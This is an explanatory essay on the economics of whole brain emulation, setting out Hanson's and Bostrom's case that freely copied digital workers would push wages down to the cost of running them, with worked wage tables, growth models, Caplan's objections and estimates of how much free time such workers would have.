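# Malthusian wages in an economy of copied minds, and whether its workers would be better off not existing

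## Emulated workers and Malthus's model

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. If somebody does, a firm that wants another engineer could copy one it already employs, and the number of workers could grow as fast as factories make computers. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson concluded that wages would then fall dramatically. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), compared the outcome to the world of Thomas Robert Malthus, the English political economist who held that population grows until most people earn just enough to live on. Writers have since argued about how bad life in such an economy would be and whether its workers would be better off not existing.

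### What an emulation is

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes the procedure that most later writers assume. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices (which destroys it) and image each slice in enough detail to show the connections between individual nerve cells. Software would turn the images into a model: a list of every cell, what it connects to and how strongly, with a rule for how each type of cell responds to its inputs. A computer would run the model, while a simulated or robotic body supplied sights and sounds and carried out movements. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts guessed that the model would have to simulate at least the firing of single cells, and perhaps the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

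Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it produces thought. Hanson compares emulation to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the program works.

Sandberg and Bostrom use the word "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diarist never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

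Progress so far has been with very small brains. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) presents a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. In mice, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. A wiring map also lacks much of what an emulation needs. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) points out that the fly map counts the synapses between two cells but omits how strong they are, how long signals take to cross them and what electrical properties each cell has. Responding to a craze for connecting the map to video games, he wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". One startup, Eon Systems, claims a full fly emulation in a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of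 a fruit fly* notes that the company had published its brain model, which builds on earlier academic work, but not the link between brain and body, which is the new part.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that a human brain could be emulated within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. The first was written by a co-author of the 2025 report, and an Allen Institute scientist also worked on that report, so the two estimates are not very independent.

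Hanson assumed that designing a human-level mind from scratch would be harder than copying one. That now looks doubtful. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, quotes a 2023 guess by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that artificial intelligence will match people across all cognitive tasks in 5 to 20 years, though Hinton offered it without much confidence. The economics changes little if designed minds come first, because they can be copied just as easily. "Digital worker" means any mind, copied or designed, that runs as software and works to pay for its upkeep. Whether the workers are copied or designed does affect how much we can infer about their feelings and wishes from our own.

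### Copying, saving and speed

Copying matters most for the labour market. A machine can copy the state of one emulated mind to new hardware while the original keeps running. The two minds are identical at first and diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson expected families of copies to form, each descended from one scanned person. In later writing he calls these families "clans" and the emulations "ems". A new copy needs no childhood or schooling, so a copy of a contract lawyer has the lawyer's skills immediately. Bostrom estimates that such a population could double in days or less, whereas a human couple can produce about one child a year, who then takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity.

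The same read-out can be stored. An emulation with a backup survives the destruction of its hardware, losing only what happened since the last save. It can also be sent over an ordinary communication line. A firm could pay once to train a worker in a trade, then save the result and run any number of copies. Hanson likens this to the software business, where sellers charge more than the cost of an extra copy to recover the cost of making the first.

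An emulated worker's speed depends on how much hardware someone is willing to pay for. One of Hanson's examples, which assumes computers built from molecular-scale mechanical parts, is a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall whose brain runs about 260 times faster than ours on 16 watts. At that rate a subjective year takes about 34 hours. Daily pay is then misleading, since a worker at that speed who earns 260 dollars a day has one dollar for each day she experiences. Hanson partly avoids this problem by stating wages per unit of product.

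### Malthus's model

In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus wrote that population grows geometrically when nothing checks it, doubling repeatedly, while food grows arithmetically, by the same amount each time. The modern version of the model requires only a weaker assumption about food, that each extra farmer adds less to the harvest than the one before because land is fixed.

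The economic historian Gregory Clark built his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) around Malthus's model. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, he defines subsistence income as the income at which the birth rate equals the death rate. Population grows above that income and shrinks below it.

In an imaginary valley, 100 farmers share the land and the harvest equally. They bring in 1,000 sacks of grain a year, or 10 each, which is the subsistence income. The harvest grows with the square root of the number of farmers, so four times as many farmers bring in only twice as much grain. Then somebody invents a plough that raises the harvest by a fifth.

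| Stage | Farmers | Harvest in sacks | Sacks per farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Just after the plough | 100 | 1,200 | 12 |
| Population growing | 121 | 1,320 | 10.9 |
| Growth stops | 144 | 1,440 | 10 |

When income is 12 sacks per person, births outnumber deaths. As more people share the same land, output per person falls, and the population stops growing when income is back to 10 sacks. The valley then has 44 percent more people, each as poor as people were before the invention. Economists call this steady state a Malthusian equilibrium.

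Who gains from the plough depends on who owns the land. If landowners hire the farmers and pay each one what the last farmer hired adds to the harvest, the square-root rule gives the landowners half of every harvest. The plough then makes the landowners permanently richer, while the wage still returns to 10 sacks. Korinek describes the pre-industrial economy in this way. People multiplied until an extra worker produced only just enough to live on, and land was the most valuable thing to own.

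Malthus's model doesn't require people to be starving. *The Malthusian Trap*, a short introduction on the forum LessWrong, notes that Malthus's second edition allowed subsistence income to differ between countries. Where custom makes people marry late and have few children, births and deaths balance at a higher income. In the model, income returns to the same level, which may or may not be miserable. Korinek uses "subsistence" to mean an income just enough to survive on, which can be lower than Clark's figure.

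### How rich countries left it

Income per head rises when output grows faster than population. In the valley this happens briefly after each invention, while in the industrial countries it has gone on for about two centuries. Korinek estimates that output in advanced countries has grown about twenty-fold since the Industrial Revolution, and that pay has also risen substantially because labour replaced land as the scarce factor.

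A twenty-fold rise over 200 years is only about 1.5 percent a year, while a population that doubles every 25 years grows at nearly 3 percent. People could have had enough children to cancel out the gains, but they didn't. Bostrom gives two reasons. Humans reproduce slowly, and few people want as many descendants as they could support, because our desires evolved under conditions that no longer hold. There are exceptions, such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose women averaged about nine children each. Hanson thought such minorities might come to dominate the population given enough time, but a few centuries is only about a dozen generations, and the world has been changing faster than selection could follow.

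Copying removes the biological brake. It also weakens the other brake, because a few minds willing to copy themselves freely can soon outnumber those who hold back. In the valley, a population growing at 1 percent a year would take about 37 years to use up the gain from the plough, while one that doubled every week would take less than four days. Bostrom adds that expansion into space would not keep average income up for long. Even if civilisation spread in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of the elapsed time, and steady doubling would eventually overtake them, as in Malthus's comparison of ratios.

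Historians disagree about how well the model fits the past. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, accuses Clark of using it to explain everything before the last 200 years, and of dismissing Angus Maddison's long-run income estimates because they conflict with the model's logic. This is a serious objection to Clark's history, but it weakens the forecast about copies less. Human populations take generations to adjust to wages, so plague, trade and invention have plenty of time to change incomes in the meantime. The population of copies would adjust in weeks, leaving much less time for such changes.

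### From Hanson to *The Age of Em*

Hanson's 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy* already contains most of the economic argument, and he was cheerful about the result. He expected total wealth to rise, ordinary people with diversified investments to gain, and most uploads (the older word for emulations) to "value life even when life is hard or short".

Bostrom cites the article for its economics and draws a gloomier picture. Writing about evolution in 2004, he feared that competition among fast-copying minds might favour "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", leaving no place for humour, love, games or friendship. He returned to the economics in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers a world where no single agent takes control, the opposite of what he calls a "singleton". According to *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, he expects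 that with cheap substitutes for people, light regulation and secure property, human wages would fall to around the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to live. If newly created minds also drew their resources from a common pool, their numbers would probably grow until resources ran short. Hanson's own book, *The Age of Em* (2016), describes a society of emulations in detail, from its cities to its working habits.

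### Three different claims

Subsistence wages would not by themselves show that digital workers would be better off not existing. That conclusion involves three separate claims. The first is that the workers would earn little, which needs an argument about costs and competition. The second is that their welfare would be low, meaning that their lives would go badly by the standards of people in rich countries today. This claim needs facts about what the wage would buy and what sort of minds would be earning it. The third is that their welfare would lie below the zero level, the point at which a life is neither better nor worse for the one who lives it than no life at all. Locating that level also requires some view of what makes a life worth living.

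Hanson and Bostrom both accept the wage claim. Hanson comes close to denying the claim about the zero level, though wanting to stay alive is not the same as having a life that goes well. Bostrom calls the world of drudgery "radically impoverished" and thinks it would be a disaster even if happier beings survived alongside it. His reason is a "tremendous loss of opportunity", because the drudges would use up resources that could have supported better lives. Such a world could be far worse than it might have been even if everyone in it were glad to be alive. So neither of these early papers argues that the typical worker's life would be worse than nothing.

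Low wages don't necessarily mean low welfare, because some good things may be very cheap for a mind in software. Hanson imagined that off-duty uploads could have whatever virtual surroundings they liked, provided the simulations did not cost too much. But he also expected competition to eliminate "frills" that add nothing to long-run productivity, so uploads might not get such comforts even if they were cheap.

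Lives could also become terrible without a fall in wages. Hanson warned that an upload who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of stolen copies, tortured into working as slaves in hidden corners. Such lives could well fall below the zero level, whatever the going wage.

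## Why wages would fall to the cost of running a copy

Hanson argued in 1994 that wages would be low, using the example of an imaginary upload who practises contract law and doesn't care whether more minds like hers exist. If someone offered to pay for a copy of her, she would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. Since the copy could earn a lawyer's wage, her decision would depend on whether that wage covered some minimum standard of living.

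If lawyers earn well above the minimum, a copy can borrow the price of its hardware from an investor, repay the loan, and still have enough to live on. In practice the lawyer would probably have feelings about copies, since she might enjoy the company and dislike the competition for clients. Those feelings raise or lower the wage above which she would agree to be copied, but there is still some such wage, and she keeps agreeing as long as lawyers earn more than that.

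Suppose 10,000 uploaded lawyers each earn 100,000 a year. Nearly all of them refuse to make copies, but three will copy themselves as long as each copy can expect to earn at least 20,000. The wage falls as the copies start work, and the three stop only when it is close to 20,000. If one of them would settle for 15,000, she keeps making copies after the other two stop, and the wage falls further. The lawyers who refused must accept the same wage or leave. Eventually there are far more lawyers than before, but most of the original ones have lost their jobs, and her copies make up a large fraction of the profession.

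It therefore matters little to the argument if most people would hate the idea. A few willing people are enough, as long as they are good at the job and too numerous to collude. Hanson admits some friction. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so he expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A large family of near-identical minds might be short of new ideas, and new workers learn most of a job by watching colleagues, which takes time. He thinks sameness could even help in contract law, because a good reputation earned by some copies would carry over to the others. If a trade has no trained upload, an investor can lend an upload the money to learn it.

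Wages could stop falling at either of two floors. The higher is the wage at which no capable upload wants another copy. The lower is the wage at which any further cut in living standards would reduce a worker's output so much that she couldn't pay even for the reduced standard. Hanson expects wages to move from the higher floor towards the lower as the most willing workers multiply.

### The parts of the long-run wage

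In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson broke the long-run wage for a type of job into three parts. In symbols,

*w = c + T/n + m*

Here *c* is the running cost of one digital worker, including hardware, energy, cooling and space. *T* is the cost of training one worker for the job, *n* is the number of copies that share the training, and *m* is the extra payoff needed to get two productive workers to compete for that type of job. If *w* and *c* are yearly amounts, *T* must be too, such as the yearly repayments on a training loan.

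Say running a copy costs 1,000 a year and repaying the training loan costs 2 million a year. Training then adds 2 to each copy's yearly wage in a trade that employs a million copies, but 20,000 in a trade that has room for only 100. Each of those 100 specialists is paid 21,000, of which 20,000 goes to whoever financed the training.

The term *m* is there because training is a sunk cost. Once two copy families have learned the same trade, each can undercut the other until the wage covers only the running cost, and neither recovers its training costs. A second family that foresees this will stay out unless it expects to earn something extra. Hanson gave no figure for *m*. It should be largest in small trades with expensive training, where a single family might have the work to itself and charge more.

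In a passage that Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson argues that most of the wage premium for being smarter, healthier or prettier would disappear, since the best worker is as easy to copy as any other. Wages would still differ between trades because training costs differ. Employers who now limit their hiring of lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more of them and fewer janitors.

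Wages stay at this level because of free entry, which means that anyone may create another worker whenever the wage exceeds the cost. If a copy costs 1,000 a year to run and can earn 1,500, an investor can make 500 a year by creating one, and so can the next investor. The gap closes only when there are enough copies to bring the wage down.

### A million workers for every one

How many copies that takes depends on how quickly extra workers lose value. Economists often use a formula known as Cobb-Douglas, in which output is

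*Y = A K^(1/3) L^(2/3)*

*L* is the number of workers, *K* is capital such as buildings and machines, and *A* is the level of technology. When employers compete, they pay each worker what the last one hired adds to output, so the share of output that goes to wages equals the exponent on labour, two thirds. The wage is then two thirds of output per worker. If capital and technology stay fixed, it is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of workers.

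Suppose the wage starts at 100,000 and a digital worker costs 1,000 a year to run. The table shows what happens for each worker the economy started with.

| Workers | Wage | Total output | Total wages | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 15 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 500 million |

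A million-fold increase in workers cuts the wage to a hundredth and raises output ten-thousandfold. Copying stops there, because one more worker would earn less than it costs to run. Labour still receives two thirds of output, as it did at the start, but the million workers' combined wages of a billion only just cover the cost of running them.

The exact numbers are unreliable, because nobody knows whether a formula fitted to ordinary economies would still hold after a million-fold change in one of its inputs. It is also odd to assume that capital stays fixed, since the return on each machine has risen ten-thousandfold and investors would almost certainly build more.

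### Copying against investment and invention

If capital and technology grow as well, the same formula gives the growth of the wage:

*wage growth = productivity growth + 1/3 × (capital growth − worker growth)*

Suppose capital's share of output is one third, productivity improves by 2 percent a year, and capital grows by 20 percent a year, much faster than in any economy today. Wages then hold steady if the number of workers grows by 26 percent a year. They fall if it grows faster and rise if it grows more slowly.

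| Workers double every | What happens to the wage |
|---|---|
| 10 years | Rises about 6 percent a year |
| 3 years | Rises about 1 percent a year |
| 1 year | Falls from 100,000 to 1,000 in about 32 years |
| 1 month | Falls from 100,000 to 1,000 in about 21 months |

If the number of copies doubles every month, investment and invention postpone by less than three weeks the point at which wages reach the cost of running a copy. People have a generation to adjust if the number doubles every year instead.

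Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated a similar race in an economy where machines take over human tasks in order of difficulty. If full automation takes 20 years, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18 percent a year. If it takes five years, the collapse begins in the third year. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves an endless tail of tasks that only people do. Wages collapse there too, but they recover once enough capital has built up around the remaining work.

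Free entry removes that way out for digital workers who can do everything. Suppose the economy in the first table has reached a wage of 1,000 and then capital doubles. The wage rises by about a quarter, which makes new copies profitable, and the number of workers doubles until the wage is back at 1,000. If technology doubles output instead, the wage doubles, and the population has to grow eightfold, or double three times, to cancel the gain. Malthus's farmers stayed poor because land was scarce, but wages here would fall even if land were unlimited. As long as people can add workers faster than the things that make workers productive, any wage above the running cost attracts more copies.

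### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the race into a standard model of economic growth. Output is

*Y = A L^α K^β M^γ*, with *L = H + U*

*M* is ordinary computers, which help workers do their jobs, and *K* is all other capital, including education. *H* is human labour, and *U* is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace a person, whether uploads or something else. The crucial assumption is that the labour supply is *L = H + U*, so one more machine worker adds exactly as much to it as one more human would.

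An investor can use computing hardware as an ordinary computer or as a machine worker, and will choose whichever earns more. If people buy both, both must earn the same. Each year, the hardware must earn enough to cover the interest its owner could have collected on the purchase price, plus the fall in its value. At 10 percent interest, with computer prices falling 35 percent a year, a computer bought for 1,000 must bring in 450 a year. Once machine workers exist, that is also the wage for the work the computer could do, so the wage falls as fast as computer prices do. Before then, machine workers cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds any, and wages rise along with output per person.

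Growth changes as well. In steady growth,

*growth of output = (g_A + a g_H + b d) / (1 − β − b)*

where *g_A* is the growth of general technology, *g_H* is human population growth and *d* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Before machine workers, *a* is the labour exponent *α* and *b* is the computer exponent *γ*. Afterwards *a* is zero and *b* is *α + γ*, because labour has become something a computer factory can make. Hanson sets *α* at 0.25, *β* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.02, with technology growing 1 percent a year, population 1.5 percent, and computer prices halving every two years. Growth goes from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent. The economy used to double every 16 years and now doubles every 18 months. Since the wage is halving every two years at the same time, the workforce must be doubling about every ten months.

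In one variation of his model, some jobs stay exclusively human, perhaps because customers enjoy the status of being waited on by a person. If those jobs keep a 5 percent share of output, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it. In another, technology improves with experience, and small changes have large effects. Cutting the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate. A model this sensitive is a poor guide to actual growth rates.

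Hanson calls his main estimates conservative, mostly because technology doesn't speed up in them. But he also assumes that new capital of every kind is available instantly and never wears out, and that computers keep getting cheaper at the same rate forever, none of which is conservative. To show that such fast growth wasn't absurd, he cited his earlier projection from historical trends, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every year or two. That date has passed without such growth. But the wage result doesn't depend on the projection, because it follows from perfect substitution and investors' freedom to choose what to build.

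### Who receives the surplus

In the first table, capital owners end up with 500 million for every 50,000 they had before. More generally, the surplus goes to whoever owns something that copying can't multiply. Korinek expects computer chips and robots to become cheap eventually, while land, energy and raw materials stay in limited supply. Hardware owners would therefore do very well while hardware is scarce and less well later. Among the digital workers, a copy family with a rare skill could collect the term *m*, at least until another family learned it.

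Ordinary people would share in the surplus if they owned some of these assets, including shares in the firms that lend to new copies. Hanson thought that if enough of the copies' wages went to repay such loans, most people who hadn't uploaded could stop working and still get richer. Caplan agreed, and in Econlib's *What the Future Holds* he summed up their view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Simon is the economist Julian Simon, who thought population growth makes people richer. On this view humans would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots would have to live on their wages.

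People would also have to keep the property. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan pointed out that fast minds would live through very many generations in one calendar year. He estimated that if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance of a seizure within a year would be around 40 percent. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered a comfortable human retirement as "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the era, which might last a year or two.

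### Could a human live on the same wage?

If people and digital workers do the same jobs, they earn the same wage for the same output, and a wage that covers the cost of running a computer may be too low to feed a person. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) examines this possibility for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a technology that can replace human workers in every task. According to the essay, computing capacity grows faster than most other capital. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge project. The number of workers could therefore grow faster than the equipment that makes them productive, which would push wages down. But the same technology would also speed up construction and research, and the essay acknowledges that wages might hold up or even rise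 for many years.

The longer-run case depends on land. Duplicating the Earth and everything on it would double output and leave wages unchanged. But land can't be duplicated, so doubling only workers and capital produces less than twice as much, and wages fall unless technology makes up the difference. Epoch AI argues that it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, the scarcity of land and energy would push wages down. Computers would compete with farms for land, and the wage floor would be the cost of powering a machine.

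The essay puts the chance that human wages crash below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and roughly 2 in 3 within 100 years. It presents both figures as guesses, not calculations. They cover only wages, and Epoch AI is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, government support or charity.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more favourable result for human workers. Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do all work using a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. In the long run, computers do all the work that growth depends on, and a person's wage equals the value of the computing power needed to replace her. If she does work that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or hospitality, she may never compete with machines, but her wage stays below that value. Labour's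 share of output shrinks towards zero because each human brain is equivalent to 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, while the economy's total computing capacity, already around 10^21, could in theory reach 10^54.

Yet total wages end up no lower than before. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving a small cross-section of the workforce into a zone without the new technology. These workers could produce as much there as they used to, so if the wider economy is using them efficiently, they must be contributing at least that much where they are. The proof fails if anything besides computing power and skill is scarce, since people in the zone would compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy. Restrepo thinks machines would also expand the supply of land and energy.

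In Restrepo's economy, server rents and wages stay high because extra computing power never loses its value, whereas in Hanson's model computers get cheaper and wages fall with them. The difference hardly matters to the digital workers, because in both models their wage equals the cost of running them. Suppose one server can do an accountant's work, and could earn 80,000 a year doing something else. A human accountant can then earn 80,000 and spend it on food and a house. A digital accountant also earns 80,000 but owes all of it for the server, so it has nothing left over.

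### New customers, and trade with the copies

Every new worker is also a new customer, as people often reply to forecasts like these, and US wages have risen since 1800 despite enormous population growth. This answers fears of mass unemployment. In the worked example, all million workers have jobs and buyers for what they make. But output has risen only ten-thousandfold, while the number of workers has risen a millionfold. The new workers' spending can't raise what one more of them adds to production. For that, each would have to arrive with its own share of buildings, machines and land, as in the duplicated Earth. A better objection is that more minds have more ideas. They probably would, and productivity would grow faster, but the extra productivity would make further copies profitable, so wages would stay up only while ideas arrived faster than copies.

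Another reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a digital worker can draft 100 contracts or grow 10 sacks of grain a year, and costs 1,000 a year to run. Competition then sets the price of a contract at 10 and a sack at 100. A human who can produce one contract or one sack a year should grow grain, where her disadvantage is smaller. She will always find a buyer and will earn 100 a year. Epoch AI accepts the principle but points out that it sets no lower limit on the wage. Korinek makes the same point with horses, which still have a comparative advantage over engines in some tasks, though the engine destroyed most of their economic value.

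As long as the human in this example owns her field, she is no worse off than she would be alone, because she can grow her one sack and eat it. If she rents the field, she is bidding against people who could use it to grow 10 sacks or to put up a building full of computers. A digital worker can't live off a field, and it has to pay for hardware from the moment it starts running.

### Why earlier machines raised wages

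Two centuries of automation have made workers richer, partly because machines lower prices, so a given wage buys more. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* gives the example of multiplication. A person needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers. A smartphone can do about 500 billion such multiplications in that minute, at around a five-thousandth of the cost of the person's time.

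Hanson explains why this could go on for a long time and then stop. A second version of his model has many types of job, ranked by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Each job makes the others more valuable, so when computers take over the easy ones, the people doing the rest become more productive and their pay rises. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs higher in the ranking. Human wages keep rising while plenty of jobs are left to humans, and fall when few are left, unless the human advantage in the last jobs is practically unlimited. The change could be quick. If the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, and computer prices halve every two years, machines could go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years, provided that output per person grew by 22 percent a year over that time.

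This model predicts that wages will rise for a long time before they fall, so a long record of rising wages isn't evidence against it. This is a slight weakness in the model, because the same record also fits the view that wages will keep rising. The two views differ on whether some valuable work will always be beyond machines. It seems fairly clear that an accurate emulation of a human brain could do any work a human brain can, at least where customers don't insist on a biological person.

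Cheaper goods help digital workers less than they help humans. A digital worker mostly needs to buy hardware and power. When those get cheaper, the running cost falls, new copies become profitable at the old wage, and the wage drops to the new cost. In the worked example, halving the running cost to 500 would leave eight times as many workers earning half as much.

### Caplan's objections

Caplan objected most strongly to the speed of growth in *The Age of Em*. The book assumes an economy that doubles every month, partly because a 3D printer might be able to reproduce itself in weeks, and partly because farming and then industry each sped up growth by a large factor. Caplan thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent this, from natural resources to something as simple as zoning, and says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson replied that the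 same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps, which obstacles delayed until people overcame them. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan answered that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and he predicted that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists would side with him.

Caplan's argument seems stronger here. Two earlier jumps are very little data, and physical construction has to keep pace with everything else. But the wage claim doesn't depend on monthly doubling. In the second table, the wage would still fall to 1,000 in about 32 years if the number of workers doubled once a year. If computer factories are the bottleneck, so that workers can multiply no faster than other capital, hardware stays scarce and its owners collect a high rent, as in Restrepo's economy. Human wages might then hold up, though a digital worker would still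 hand its earnings to the hardware owner. Caplan himself accepts that wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and robots.

Caplan's other economic objection is that the owners of emulations might motivate them with pain instead of wages. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan answered that free workers would quit, but emulations might be unable to. Hanson replied that threats seem to help only with routine physical labour, and that the few hundred most productive people alive, who are the most likely to be copied, don't work out of fear of torture. Caplan countered that Stalin's nuclear scientists did difficult creative work quickly under threat of execution. He added that past slave owners didn't know what each slave could do, so high quotas led to a lot of wasteful punishment, whereas an owner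 with a thousand copies of one person would know almost exactly what to demand.

One weapons programme is weak evidence about what makes people productive over a whole career. Still, the objection does point to a gap in the contract lawyer's story, in which she decides whether to allow a copy. Her minimum wage protects the copies only if nobody can make one without her consent. Hanson told io9 that supply and demand can't determine whether emulations would be slaves or free, though he thought slavery would offer little profit when wages are already near subsistence. An owner would save only the difference between the lowest wage a willing worker accepts and the cost of running her. If that difference is small, owners gain little from slavery, but free workers also earn very little beyond their running costs.

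## How a digital worker could have less than a poor farmer

Writers on this subject use "subsistence wage" for four different amounts. Clark means the income at which births equal deaths, which was 10 sacks of grain a year in the imaginary valley. A farmer there might stay alive on 4 sacks, which would be the bodily minimum. The gap can be wide. Clark's examples include China and Polynesia, where parents killed some newborns, and England, where bad sanitation raised the death rate. Fewer people then shared the land, so the survivors ate better.

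The running cost is a digital worker's nearest equivalent to a bodily minimum, since a worker that can't pay for its hardware and power stops. The fourth amount, the productive minimum, is the lower of Hanson's two wage floors. It is the point at which a further cut in living standards would lose more in output than it saved. This minimum can't be lower than the running cost, and it is higher if the worker needs anything besides hardware and power to work well.

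Rest breaks belong to the productive minimum, because an employer who abolished them would lose money. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes figures from *The Age of Em* on mental fatigue, in which performance falls by about 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 percent for each minute of rest. At that rate, somebody who works for ten hours without stopping averages 70 percent of her best. If she takes six minutes off after every hour, she averages 97 percent while working, or 88 percent with the breaks counted as lost time. An evening of games that doesn't improve her output is not part of the productive minimum, even if she enjoys it very much.

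### What a farmer's income had to cover

Farmers who earned only enough to feed themselves could not raise children, so their numbers would shrink until incomes recovered. To keep their population steady, farmers had to earn enough to also pay for marriage, pregnancy and years of feeding children too young to work.

Rest came from the seasons and the limits of the body. The Roman writer Columella counted 290 working days in the farming year, with 45 days for holidays and bad weather and 30 for rest after sowing, according to ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), a series on a history blog, so about one day in five was free of farm work. Small plots also limited how much field work was worth doing. In another instalment, ACOUP estimates that a small household needed between 28 and 64 days of field labour a year from the wife, helped by a six-year-old daughter. The rest of her year was still busy with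 cooking, making clothes and looking after the children.

Because digital workers can be copied, their number can hold steady or grow at a wage that supports only one adult, with nothing for children. Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest human value to change in uploads, but he also thought children would be a poor investment, because adult copies could supply fresh perspectives more cheaply. Digital workers also have no slow season like a farmer's winter. The last hour of contract drafting in a day is worth about as much as the first if the worker is still alert.

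Workers are more likely to keep companionship. In the *Introduction* to his book, Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams, whose members then work, socialise and retire together. He also expects emulations to be married more often than people are today, because married people are more productive. If having a spouse makes someone work better, marriage is part of the productive minimum. But productive people may just find it easier to marry. In that case, a copy could give up marriage without working less well, and would have more time to sell.

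### How much time the wage would leave

A worker that runs all day must pay for 24 hours of hardware, including the hours when it isn't working. If it earns *w* for each hour of work and costs *c* for each hour it runs, it has to work 24 × *c*/*w* hours a day. The share of its time free from work is

*free share = 1 − c/w*

Here *w* is the wage left after any repayments for training.

| Running cost divided by hourly wage | Free time in 24 hours |
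|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18 hours |
| 0.5 | 12 hours |
| 0.9 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 0.99 | 14 minutes |
| 0.999 | 86 seconds |

These are hours as the worker experiences them, so changing its speed makes no difference. Slate Star Codex suggests that a firm could run an emulation a thousand times faster during its week off, so that the holiday took only ten minutes. The firm would get its worker back quickly, but the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, so the holiday would cost as much as before.

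Hanson's figures are near the top of the table. In *The Age of Em* he expects wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He also expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours a day, which corresponds to a wage of twice the running cost. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, noticed that the book used roughly that ratio and objected that his principles implied wages equal to hardware cost.

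The reader seems right about the direction. An emulation that wants 12 free hours a day needs an hourly wage of twice its hourly running cost, while one that accepts a single free hour needs only about 4 percent more than that cost. The second emulation can therefore charge little more than half as much for the same work.

The lowest rows don't fit a worker that sleeps as much as a person. An emulation accurate enough to do a person's job would probably need that much sleep, and its hardware has to keep running while it sleeps. If it sleeps for eight hours a day, it needs an hourly wage of at least one and a half times its hourly running cost to survive. The figure of 14 minutes therefore fits only a designed mind that never sleeps or an emulation altered so that it doesn't need to. Copying is another way around the problem.

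### Workers who live for one shift

Suppose one emulation rests for eight hours. A firm then makes 1,000 copies of it, has each work an eight-hour shift, and ends them all. The copies work 8,000 hours between them and the original rested eight, so about one experienced hour in 1,000 is rest. The firm has paid for 8,008 hours of hardware, so it can break even when an hour's work is worth only 0.1 percent more than an hour's running cost.

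Slate Star Codex describes a similar arrangement, and another for a surgeon who performs five operations a day. When she gets tired, the hospital lets her finish the operation, then deletes her and loads the version saved after a good night's sleep, so one night's sleep is enough for every operation the hospital will ever need.

Hanson calls a copy made for a short task a "spur", and estimates in *The Age of Em* that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. This matches the leisure formula, since an emulation that lives continuously and works 8 to 12 hours a day needs two or three hours of hardware for every hour of work. But the firm loses whatever the copies would have learned, which matters little for routine surgery and a great deal for a long research project. Hanson still expects spurs to do most of the work, often in tasks that last about an hour.

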